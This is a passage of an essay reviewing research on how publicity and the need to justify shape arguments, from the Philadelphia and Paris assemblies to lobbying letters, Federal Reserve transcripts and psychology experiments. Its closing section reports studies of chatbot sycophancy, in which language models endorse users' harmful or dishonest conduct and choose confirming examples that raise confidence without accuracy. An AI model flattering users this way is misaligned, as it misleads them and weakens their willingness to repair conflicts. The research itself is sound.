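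Elster thinks the closed debates at Philadelphia were often excellent, with little jargon and a good deal of reasoning. He finds the public debates in Paris full of demagogy, with parties taking ever more radical positions for tactical reasons and then being unable to retreat. But delegates also bargained harder at Philadelphia. Southern delegates hardly tried to argue that slavery was right, apart from Charles Pinckney's lame remark that the example of the whole world justified it. They threatened to leave the Union and warned that a constitution hostile to the slave states might not be ratified. Elster suggests that in public they might have had to be less blunt.

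The southern delegates might not have conceded anything more in an open meeting, however. The audience would have included southern planters as well as northern critics of slavery, and the planters would have wanted their delegates to stand firm. The enslaved people whose future was at stake had no way to punish a delegate for a bad argument.

Elster ranked the possible arrangements by a standard that combines efficiency and fairness, though he declined to say how he would weigh the two. He thought that argument was better than bargaining in both open and closed meetings, and that closed meetings were better for both methods because they leave less room for outbidding and premature commitments. Closed argument therefore comes first and public bargaining last. But people are more likely to bargain in private and to argue in front of an audience, so in practice the choice is usually between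 closed bargaining and public argument. Elster did not say which of these is better in general. He expected public debate to extract concessions from the powerful, but he did not conclude that meetings should be open.

He also admits that he treats the setting as the cause of the differences between the assemblies. Size could explain some of the speechmaking, and the Paris deputies worked first under threat from the king's troops and later under pressure from crowds. Bargaining also continued in France despite the publicity. Three leading radicals met Mounier in private and offered him a second chamber and an absolute royal veto in return for concessions, such as ending the king's right to dissolve the Assembly. Mounier refused, saying that it was wrong to bargain over matters of principle, and in September 1789 the Assembly voted down the second chamber.

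### Lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm

In *Taking Transparency Seriously*, the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin accepts much of Elster's reasoning but thinks it confuses arguing, which aims to change the other side's mind, with using arguments. An audience makes threats and vote trading awkward, but it gives a politician no new reason to care whether his opponents are persuaded. He is likely to aim his arguments at the spectators instead, which Naurin calls public relations.

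Naurin also asks who the spectators are. Deliberative theorists usually imagine citizens who expect reasons based on the common good, while negotiation theorists imagine constituents who already know what they want and are checking that their representative fights for it. Most representatives face both groups. A lobbyist for dairy farmers might tell an official in private that a new rule would make milk too expensive for poor families, but may need to say in front of his members that it will ruin them. Naurin therefore measures publicity by the variety of the audience. By this measure, a speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents and independent experts.

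Naurin tested these ideas on business lobbyists, who have an obvious private interest. In Sweden almost anything sent to the government on paper becomes public, so a company that writes to a ministry knows that outsiders can read its letter. Letters to the European Commission used to be confidential. When the European Union adopted new rules on access to documents in 2001, the Commission applied them to old letters too, and Naurin obtained about seventy that companies and business associations had written in the belief that they would stay secret. He compared these with letters to Swedish ministries from the same industries, including chemicals, transport and electronics. He chose environmental policy because profit and the public interest are easy to tell apart there.

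Naurin classified each justification as self-regarding ("this policy is good for us"), other-regarding (appealing to other people's interests) or ideal-regarding (appealing to a goal such as a clean environment). Because letters sent to two capitals might differ for many reasons, he also conducted 18 interviews with lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm. He gave them all essentially the same invented client, a road transport organization that wanted to stop or soften an environmental proposal, and asked how it should make its case.

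In *Public deliberation*, Naurin reported that industry lobbyists tended to stress their group's selfish interests more in public than in private, the opposite of what we would expect if publicity purified arguments. In *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), he concluded that the positive force of publicity "seems to be overrated". He also found that successful lobbyists argued instead of bargaining even in the most secretive settings, and that they had to adapt to what he calls the norms of the forum. In *Backstage behaviour* (2007), an article on the same research, he says that the results support negotiation theory, but that it cannot explain the lobbyists' conduct in private without help from the deliberative view.

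The greater selfishness in public counts against Elster's expectation that an audience pushes people toward impartial language, but how strongly depends on whether anyone read the Swedish letters. Naurin distinguishes transparency, which makes information available, from publicity, which requires people to pay attention to it. If no journalist requests a letter, its only audience may be the association's own members, to whom the association can send a copy. Naurin thinks the risk of exposure can be enough to change behavior, but a letter in a ministry's files is a much weaker test of Elster's expectation than a televised debate.

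The private letters support another part of Elster's theory, that selfish speakers use impartial arguments to win over people with no stake in the matter. A Commission official is such a person. She may also have to defend her decision to superiors or other departments, so she needs a reason she can repeat. A lobbyist makes her job easier, even in private, by offering an impartial argument that serves his client's interest. One listener who has to answer to other people may restrain a lobbyist more than a large public that isn't paying attention.

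Other research on lobbying complicates the contrast between selfish and impartial arguments. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a large American study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, examined how advocates try to sway legislators. According to *Lobbying, the public interest, and democracy*, arguments about whether a policy was feasible topped its list, followed by arguments about whether it served a widely shared goal. A claim that a rule won't work is neither selfish nor impartial on its face, and a company that would lose money from the rule can make it without mentioning money. Lobbyists present themselves differently when they campaign before the general public. *Self-interest in new wrapping* (Raknes and Ihlen, 2020) describes appeals to the public interest as a staple of these campaigns, in which lobbyists try to merge their private interests with a broader cause. This agrees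 with Naurin's point about audiences, since a campaign has to win over strangers.

### Scoring parliamentary debates

In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues used the Discourse Quality Index to compare debates in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Coders find each demand in a debate, meaning a statement of what should or should not be done, and score how the speaker made it.

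| What coders score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | No reason for the demand | At least two complete reasons |
| Content | Appeal to one group's interest | Appeal to the common good or to the needs of the worst off |
| Counterarguments | Speaker ignores or belittles them | Speaker acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | Speaker sticks to a fixed position | Speaker proposes a compromise |

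Coders also record interruptions and whether speakers show respect for the groups that a policy would help.

The researchers compared open plenary sessions with closed committee meetings. Members of parliament justified their demands more fully and appealed more to the common good in the open sessions, but treated one another's arguments with more respect in the closed ones. Naurin's lobbyists behaved differently in public from these politicians, probably because they answered to a trade association's members, while a member of parliament speaks to a whole electorate and often hopes to win voters from other parties.

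These results conflict with Elster's low opinion of the Paris debates less than they seem to. Committee members know the subject and one another's positions, so they can leave much unsaid, and their short remarks will score badly on justification. Plenary speakers have to spell everything out for listeners who are new to the question. Speakers may therefore give fuller reasons in public only because their audience is less informed.

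The index has another limitation as a test of hypocrisy. If a member from a mountain district says that her farmers need a subsidy, she gets the lowest score for content, however frank and reasonable she is. If she says instead that the subsidy would protect the landscape for the whole country, she gets a high score, even if she cares only about the farmers. Coders thus reward a speaker for finding an impartial equivalent. They can measure appeals to the common good, but they need other evidence to tell whether the speaker conceded anything. Naurin adds that the index does not clearly separate arguing from cooperative bargaining, and that participants seldom make their decisions in floor debates.

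### The Federal Reserve's unexpected readers

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates at its meetings. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, and twelve of them vote at any time. Staff taped the meetings in order to write minutes, and most members believed that the staff later recorded over the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that typed transcripts existed going back to 1976. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts five years after each meeting.

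Until the autumn of 1993, most members did not expect outsiders to read their exact words, but after that they knew historians and journalists would. Votes had already been public, so the change affected only what members said before voting.

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, disagreed far more in discussion than in their votes. The economist Ellen Meade found in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005) that members formally dissented 7.5% of the time between 1989 and 1997, but disagreed about short-term interest rates in discussion about 30% of the time. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), she and David Stasavage used meeting transcripts and found that members became less willing to speak up against the chairman's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. Their explanation is that members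 want to look competent, and someone who openly contradicts the chairman and turns out to be wrong will look foolish in the published record.

The economy also changed in those years, and members may have had less to disagree about. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) tried to rule out such explanations by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have less established reputations, so if members changed their behavior to protect their reputations, newcomers should have changed the most. A calmer economy should have affected both groups about equally, and subtracting the veterans' change from the newcomers' change removes any effect common to both.

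Hansen and colleagues studied 149 meetings from Greenspan's time as chairman, using a computer program that sorted what members said into 40 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. After 1993, newcomers came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, citing more figures and covering more topics. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects that Greenspan raised. Hansen and colleagues also measured whose topics other members later took up, and found that newcomers had become more influential. They concluded that publicity probably did more good by making newcomers prepare than harm by making them conform.

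This is good evidence that people change how they argue when they expect to be read, even if only five years later. It is weaker evidence about Elster's selfish speakers, because committee members were not asking for a larger share of anything. They responded by protecting their reputations for competence, and a ruler can look competent without treating anyone more fairly.

### Audiences that punish independence

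Sometimes the people who listen most closely to a speaker want him to be quiet or loyal. For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran worked with a Vietnamese online newspaper to publish profiles of randomly chosen members of the country's National Assembly, including what they had said when questioning ministers. On average the profiles made little difference, but where many people used the internet, the members with profiles took less part in later sessions and did worse at the next election. In a one-party state, the officials who approve candidates are a more dangerous audience than the voters, and publicity made it easier for those officials to see who was causing trouble.

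Parties in a democracy can use published records in a similar way. Members of the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted by raising their hands until 2014, when an electronic system began to publish many of their individual votes. Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer (2018), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, used video recordings to work out how members had voted before the change. They found that members voted with their party more often once outsiders could easily check their votes. By Bentham's standard, whether this was an improvement would depend on whether party leaders favored the greater number of people or the smaller.

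American state legislatures allow a larger comparison, because many states have "sunshine laws" that require public bodies to meet in the open, but some exempt the legislature. In *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2021), Jeffrey Harden and Justin Kirkland found little evidence that legislatures subject to these laws compromised less than the exempt ones. Negotiation theorists would have expected deadlock and deliberative theorists an improvement, but neither appeared. This may be because few voters watch legislative meetings, or because legislators strike their deals before the meeting starts.

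When people move decisions from open meetings to informal ones, Naurin calls it decision-making leakage. He warns that it can leave fewer people with any say, because weaker participants may not hear about the informal meeting. Margot Wallström, then a vice-president of the European Commission, complained that since the EU's ministers had opened some of their sessions, they had made their most important compromises over lunches and dinners. In 2001, 49 Swedish municipalities routinely held open committee meetings, 54 did so occasionally and 186 kept them closed. Some that had opened their meetings later closed them again because the discussions had become too stiff. When Naurin wrote in 2006, nobody had studied leakage systematically, and it is hard to study because informal meetings leave no minutes.

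Officials may not value openness for its own sake when they choose whom to work with. In *Political Judgment above Transparency*, Joel Martinsson used a survey experiment to ask 1,659 Swedish politicians about cooperating with interest groups. A lack of transparency mattered to some of them, but as the title suggests, their political judgment counted for more. These were survey answers, and the politicians might act differently when a real organization asks for a meeting.

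### Fairer words and fairer decisions

Transcripts and letters are good evidence of how people talk. Coders can check one another's scores, and at the Federal Reserve researchers can follow the same members before and after the disclosure rules changed. But Elster's claim is about the fairness of decisions, which is much harder to measure.

Suppose that councilors from a rich district and a poor one are dividing a road budget of 100, and that by any reasonable measure of need the poor district should get 60. In a closed meeting, the rich district's councilors threaten to block the whole budget and get 55. In an open meeting, they argue that money should go where traffic is heaviest, which is in their own district, and again get 55. Someone scoring how well speakers justify their demands would rate the open meeting far higher, although the poor district gets 45 either way. If the traffic argument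 had won the rich district only 50, the audience would have gained the poor district 5. But nobody could tell this from the transcript of the open meeting alone, and real councils do not decide the same budget twice.

The Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, reviewed recent work on legislatures in *Parliamentary Transparency* (2024) and reported a significant lack of evidence that transparency reforms do good. This does not show that the reforms fail, because few researchers have studied their effects. The existing research also covers few countries. The review cites a finding that the 30 most studied legislative chambers account for about 89% of all articles on legislative politics, and most of the scholarship on transparency concerns Western countries.

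Markus Spörndli, who helped develop the Discourse Quality Index, studied outcomes in the German committee that settles disputes between the two houses of parliament. The committee meets in private but keeps minutes that researchers can read years later. Better arguments were associated with unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. They made little difference to whether those decisions helped the worst off, which depended mostly on what the committee's majority already wanted. Because the meetings were all closed, Spörndli could not measure the effect of an audience. But his result casts doubt on the idea that good arguments lead to fair decisions, at least where one side has a majority.

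## Experiments on people who must justify what they do

An experimenter can give the same decision to two randomly formed groups and tell only one that it will have to explain itself, a comparison that real councils don't offer. In some of these experiments, people behave better when they have to give a reason, but in others, having a reason to give makes them behave worse.

### Explaining a judgment to a stranger

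Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to justify their thoughts or actions to somebody. In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, students read the evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some saw the incriminating evidence first and others saw it last. The order should have made no difference, but students who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Students who knew before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake. Those who found out only after reading were as biased as students who never had to justify their verdict.

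Accountability can affect more than what people say. If accountable students had only been choosing safer things to say, a warning after the reading should have worked as well as one before it. It did not, so the early warning must have changed how they took in the evidence.

In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked students for their views on disputed political questions. Each student expected to justify those views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they did not know. Students who knew the listener's opinions shifted their own toward them, while the others considered more sides of the question. Students who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort thinking of reasons it was right.

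*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concludes that people think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares how people reached their decision, not just how it turned out. People who know what the audience wants to hear can say it, and those who have already made up their minds tend to defend their decision rather than reconsider it.

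A ruler who decides first and then sends his advisers to look for a principle is like the student who got the warning late. Elster's selfish speaker is better placed, at least if he faces a mixed assembly and has to guess which proposals it will find suspicious. Elster expected this guessing to moderate the proposal, and the accountability experiments suggest that it may also improve the speaker's thinking.

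Having to justify a decision does not always improve people's thinking, and some decisions are easy to defend but not very good. Hall (2015) lists several harmful effects, including more age stereotyping in one experiment and wasted resources in another. In the second, a 1978 study by Sheldon Adelberg and Daniel Batson, participants distributed financial aid when there was not enough for everyone. Those who had to account for their choices tended to spread the money so thinly that it did less good. Giving every applicant something is easy to justify to them, even if nobody receives enough to pay the fees.

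Most of the classic accountability experiments used modest numbers of students, and nobody seems to have repeated them with samples as large as psychologists now consider adequate. The difference between early and late warnings has appeared in several kinds of judgment, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### People reminded that they break their own rule

Another group of experiments used a procedure psychologists call induced hypocrisy to test something like the consistency constraint. A participant first urges other people to follow a rule she believes in, and the experimenter then gets her to recall times she broke it. She is a hypocrite only in that she does not follow her own rule, since she never set out to look better than she is.

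In *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991), Aronson, Fried and Stone had college students argue for condom use as protection against AIDS. Students who had also thought about their own lapses said they meant to use condoms more. People don't always act on their intentions, so in a study published in 1994, Jeff Stone and colleagues repeated the procedure with 72 students and then gave them a chance to buy condoms very cheaply while the experimenter was out of the room.

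Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, observed people's behavior directly. During a drought in California, a student posing as a member of a campus water office stopped 80 women on their way from the swimming pool to the showers. Some answered questions that brought out how often they wasted water, some signed a flyer urging others to take shorter showers ("If I can do it, so can you!"), some did both and some did neither. A second student stood under a nearby shower and timed each woman's shower with a waterproof watch, without knowing which group she was in.

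| Group | Bought condoms (Stone) | Average shower (Dickerson) | Turned water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urged others and recalled lapses | 83% | 221 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Recalled lapses only | 50% | 248 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Urged others only | 33% | 241 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Neither | 44% | 302 seconds | 7 of 20 |

The condom results are what the theory predicts. Urging others did nothing by itself, and people changed only when somebody also reminded them of their lapses. The shower results are less clear. Women who both answered the questions and signed the flyer took showers 27% shorter than women who did neither, but the difference between them and the women who did only one could easily be due to chance. These three groups turned off the tap equally often. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the women who did only one felt a milder version of the same discomfort, but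 the questions and the flyer may also have simply reminded people to save water.

The general finding has held up fairly well. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* and found that the procedure increased both good intentions and good behavior. They could not tell whether it works by making people uncomfortable, because too few studies had measured this. They also found that recalling one's lapses could be enough, without the speech. If so, the speech matters less than the person who brings up the lapses, and a ruler's declared principles may likewise have little effect until somebody quotes them.

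More recent work suggests that the strength of the shared norm matters. In the five experiments of *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, with 774 participants, people changed more when they believed more strongly that others supported the norm. In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues told French students that most of their fellow students disapproved of discrimination, that most did not discriminate, or both, and then asked them to recall times when they had avoided or criticized a foreigner. Students told both offered more time to an antidiscrimination group and discriminated less in a computer game in which they threw a ball to players of different races. The study had only 80 students in four groups, but few studies of induced hypocrisy measure behavior at all.

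Every swimmer in the shower study said she favored saving water, so the researchers only had to remind people of something they already wanted. Elster's claim, however, is about people who do not hold the principle they profess. The procedure would probably work on a ward manager who sincerely believes in taking turns but has let herself forget her own rule. Reminding a cynical manager of the rule in private would achieve little, because she does not believe in it.

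### Debaters who come to believe their side

People who argue for a position often end up believing it. *Alchemies of the Mind* discusses experiments in which George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 160 participants the same file about an injured motorcyclist who was suing a driver. Compared with those who played the driver, those who played the motorcyclist predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more, and they thought a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. In a follow-up with 94 participants, some learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Their negotiations broke down 6% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had known from the start. An exact replication in 2019 found the same bias in people's estimates, but about half as large.

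Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the effect among skilled, experienced debaters. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Tournament organizers assign sides at random, so a debater might have to argue against the European Union's freedom of movement while privately supporting it. After the debaters had prepared for fifteen minutes, and just before the speeches, the researchers asked them to judge factual statements that would help one side or the other, predict which side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and divide some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic.

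The two sides had held the same beliefs at the start of the tournament, but after fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters thought factual claims that favored their side were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. An hour of hearing the other side narrowed the gap on facts only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence grew to about 8. The debaters had listened, since they could name more opposing arguments afterward. Raising the reward for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not reliably reduce the bias.

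Before the debate, the side debaters were arguing for made almost no difference to how they divided money between charities, though a small difference appeared afterward. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the online survey, in which debaters were short of time when they reached the question. It may also be easier to change people's beliefs about the facts than what they are willing to pay for.

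They found two explanations for the shift that matter for Elster. Debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side, and then seem to have forgotten that their search had been one-sided. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. A speaker who has convinced himself is therefore more convincing to others, which would make an audience less suspicious and let him ask for more.

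A large replication supports the idea that making an argument, rather than feeling uncomfortable about it, changes people's opinions. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories to test a classic prediction. People who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion should feel more discomfort than people who have to write it, and should change their opinion more to escape that discomfort. Being free to refuse made no difference. Both groups moved toward the position they had argued for, by an average of about 1 point on the rating scale, compared with about half a point among people who wrote on a neutral topic. Participants who felt more uncomfortable moved less.

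One of Elster's worries was that people who come to believe their own talk of the common good do so only to escape discomfort. These results make that worry less pressing. People who look for reasons find some, and their opinions shift a little, which is roughly what defenders of public deliberation had in mind.

Self-persuasion strengthens whatever principle the speaker chose, so it does good only if the audience made her choose a decent one. Suppose the cynical ward manager announces that everyone should take turns working at Christmas. If she has to defend the rule all year, she may come to believe in it and work her own shift without complaint. But if she announces that managers need more rest because they carry more responsibility, she may come to believe that instead. A nurse who complains would then face a manager who sincerely believes in her rule and has several arguments for it.

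Even a speaker who comes to believe in a selfish principle may gain nothing by it. According to Elster, Loewenstein and colleagues found that the motorcyclists' inflated ideas of what was fair did not significantly raise their settlements.

### Room to look away

An excuse can work even if nobody says it aloud. In an experiment described in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had 19 students each choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Fourteen chose the equal split. Another 32 students also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but did not know how their choice would affect the stranger. In half of the cases the $6 option left the stranger with $1, and in the other half it was better for both of them. The students could find out which case they were in for free by clicking a button.

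Fourteen of the 32 students never clicked. Among the 16 whose selfish option hurt the stranger, only six chose the equal split, so the proportion choosing it fell from about three-quarters to just over a third. Students in the second group were no greedier than those in the first, but they could tell themselves that they had not known about the harm.

The samples were tiny, but later studies have confirmed the basic result. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 56 versions of the experiment, with more than 6,500 participants in total. About 40% of people avoided free information about how their choice affected others, and people behaved generously about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenter told them. Dana and colleagues found a larger drop, but effects usually shrink when researchers repeat a striking experiment.

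A reason that mentions someone else's welfare works in a similar way. The review *Collaborative Dishonesty* covers 87,771 decisions in experiments where people could lie to increase their group's earnings. People lied more when their partners did, and more as the task went on. The results suggest that concern for others increases lying, because people can feel they are helping their partners, while the wish to seem honest reduces it. Macey's legislators, who described private deals as serving the public interest, also had colleagues to help.

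People who are paid to recommend something can come to believe in it, which excuses their taking the payment. In an experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche (2017), 99 participants acted as financial advisers, and some earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. When they later invested for themselves, those who had earned the commission were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose that asset, although they no longer gained anything from recommending it.

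Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested in *Justifying Dissent* (2023) whether having a rationale makes people more willing to dissent in public. They had all the participants, who were liberal Twitter users, read a criminologist's article arguing that police reduce violent crime. They then asked them whether they would post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police, an awkward thing for a liberal to say at the time. One version of the tweet implied that the user had read the article before taking a position, and the other implied that he had read it only afterward. Participants were more willing to post the first version, which let them present the article as a reason for their view.

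Other participants, shown the tweets, thought a tweet's author was less prejudiced if he seemed to have read the evidence first, and were less inclined to deny him a small bonus. Bursztyn and colleagues found the same pattern among conservatives, who were readier to express hostility to immigrants when they could cite evidence for it. The design is persuasive because the two versions of each tweet express the same opinion and cite the same article, and differ only in the apparent role of the evidence.

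In terms of the imperfection constraint, the rationale made listeners less suspicious, and speakers seem to have expected this. This can be a good thing, since liberals who doubted that defunding the police was wise may have had a useful point that they were afraid to make. But the same cover was available for a view that many people would like to keep shameful, and the study suggests that audiences can go easier on a speaker without checking whether his reason is good, or even whether it is his real one.

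### Elster's proposed test

Elster proposed an experiment in which people choose between maxims of fairness that suit them perfectly and ones that suit them only moderately well. Nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment, but several economists have come close. In James Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000), pairs of students earned money together by preparing letters for mailing, and one student then divided it. Some students earned more per letter for arbitrary reasons. Students dividing money with their own partner kept more than a neutral person would have given them, and they showed some of the same bias when they later divided money between two strangers. Ismael Rodriguez-Lara and Luis Moreno-Garrido (2012) had students earn money by answering questions at different rates of pay. The students who divided the total tended to follow whichever principle of justice favored them.

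Both results suggest that people choose the principle that best serves their interests, contrary to Elster's prediction. But the principles in such experiments are moderate. Suppose Ann makes 30 baskets that sell for $2 each and Ben makes 50 that sell for $1 each, so they have $110 to share.

| Principle | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $55 | $55 |
| By number of baskets | $41.25 | $68.75 |
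| By value of baskets | $60 | $50 |

Ann will appeal to value and Ben to number, each choosing the principle that fits their own interest perfectly. Yet a student in Ann's place who could take all $110 and keeps only $60 has given up $50 to be able to cite a principle. To test Elster's idea properly, an experimenter would have to add a respectable-sounding maxim that gives one person nearly everything, then see whether people avoid it.

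Experiments on lying come closer to that. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Switzerland roll a die in private and report the result. Each student received the reported number in francs, except that a six paid nothing. Honest reports would have produced about 17% of each number, but about 35% of students reported a five, which paid the most, and 27% reported a four. Some students who had rolled a low number or a six must have lied by reporting a four, which paid a franc less than a five, presumably because it looked less suspicious. The pattern was much the same when even the researchers could not connect a report with a student. The anonymous version of Elster's test was meant to look for this result, since a person who is sure that nobody can identify him has only himself to impress.

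Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) found partial lying beyond Swiss students when they combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded that the best explanation combines a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. But the students were reporting a die roll, which is a fact, and they gave no reasons that anyone could have disputed or later used against them. The experiments therefore support the imperfection constraint as a general habit but leave open whether it governs the choice of principles.

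### From students to rulers

All of these experiments involve small amounts of money, while a ruler might have a country to lose. Schwardmann and colleagues' €50 prizes don't show how people behave when the stakes are that high. Their debaters' experience is a better reason to take the results seriously, since Boris Johnson and Michael Gove each led the Oxford Union, the university debating society, before they entered politics. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but no less overconfident about their side. The effects at the tournaments were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Part of the difference may be that journals prefer to publish striking results, so the other laboratory effects described here are probably overstated as well.

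Professionals can also respond to accountability differently from students. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about an advertisement with advertising agency employees. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasized information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, such as their own department or profession, rather than the most accurate information. This fits Tetlock's finding that people move toward their audience's opinions when they know them, which managers and rulers usually do.

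Experimenters also decide who the audience will be, when participants hear about it and what it will ask, but a powerful person can often decide all of this himself. He can announce a decision before anyone knows he is considering it, speak mainly to supporters, and ask his staff not to tell him how a policy affects the people it harms. He can avoid most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions this way and arrange something close to Dana's button. Power may also change how he decides. In experiments by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau (2013), people who felt powerful made more self-serving decisions at other people's risk, but much less so if they had to account for how they reached them. That is encouraging, though the experimenters imposed this requirement.

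Most of these experiments last about an hour, so they may also underestimate how much justifications restrain people. A participant who invokes a principle never has to meet her audience again, so nobody will later ask her why she has changed her mind. To test the consistency constraint, researchers would have to bring the same people back, reverse their positions so that the principle they had invoked now favored someone else, and let the others remind them of what they had said.

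## AI systems as suppliers of justifications

The tournament debaters who came to believe in their assigned side had fifteen minutes to find their own arguments. Anyone with a chatbot can now get arguments for almost any course of action in seconds and ask for others if the first ones seem weak. How much this helps a self-interested speaker depends on how readily the chatbot takes his side and how other people respond to its arguments.

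### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm its user's views or conduct when that is unwarranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it in 11 leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gave the models about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and about 6,500 statements about harmful or dishonest conduct. They counted the replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

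In a study by Cheng and colleagues, AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts in the study.

The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, which are probably franker than most people's friends. The study doesn't compare chatbots with an obedient human adviser, which is the comparison a ruler would want.

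Cheng and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the person in their position but the model GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm them or not to. Participants in both experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior.

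Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and added an experiment with another 801 people, describing the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirmation on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
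| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The label made no significant difference, so telling people that the flattery comes from a machine probably won't protect them. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected. They also rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the affirming model more and were readier to use it again. The effect may occur partly because the affirming replies in the live chats mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

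These are large effects for one conversation, but part of them may come from the comparison, because in the imagined dilemmas the people who did not get affirmation got criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming AI with a neutral one among 1,099 people, and found that affirmation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the benefit of a frank reply. They also measured intentions, and people who say they will apologize do not always do it.

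### Confidence without evidence

A sycophantic adviser can mislead just by choosing which true things to mention. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled a perfectly rational person who gets examples chosen to fit her current belief but assumes they are a fair sample. They proved that, on average across people who start with different guesses, such examples bring people no closer to the truth, even though each person becomes surer of her own guess.

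The experiment used a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, said how confident they were, and then got another sequence from an AI, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A natural guess is "even numbers going up by two", and an AI that picks examples to fit this guess can offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the actual rule.

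Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant thinks the two rules equally likely, and that a sequence like 8-10-12 is twice as likely to appear if her guess is right. One such example raises her confidence from 50% to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. Her guess is still wrong, although every example was accurate, and a single sequence such as 2-8-14 would have refuted it.

Batista and Griffiths found that 29.5% of participants who got random even-number sequences discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1 and 8.4% of those who used a version instructed to confirm their guesses. The ordinary model also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. More people in the random group failed to finish, which may slightly inflate its success rate, but the gap is wide.

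Few political questions have a hidden rule that settles them, but people select evidence about them in the same way. A minister who asks a chatbot for countries where emergency powers ended well can get an accurate list. Each case on it will make her surer of her plan, although she has learned nothing about how often such powers end badly.

### Moral verdicts on request

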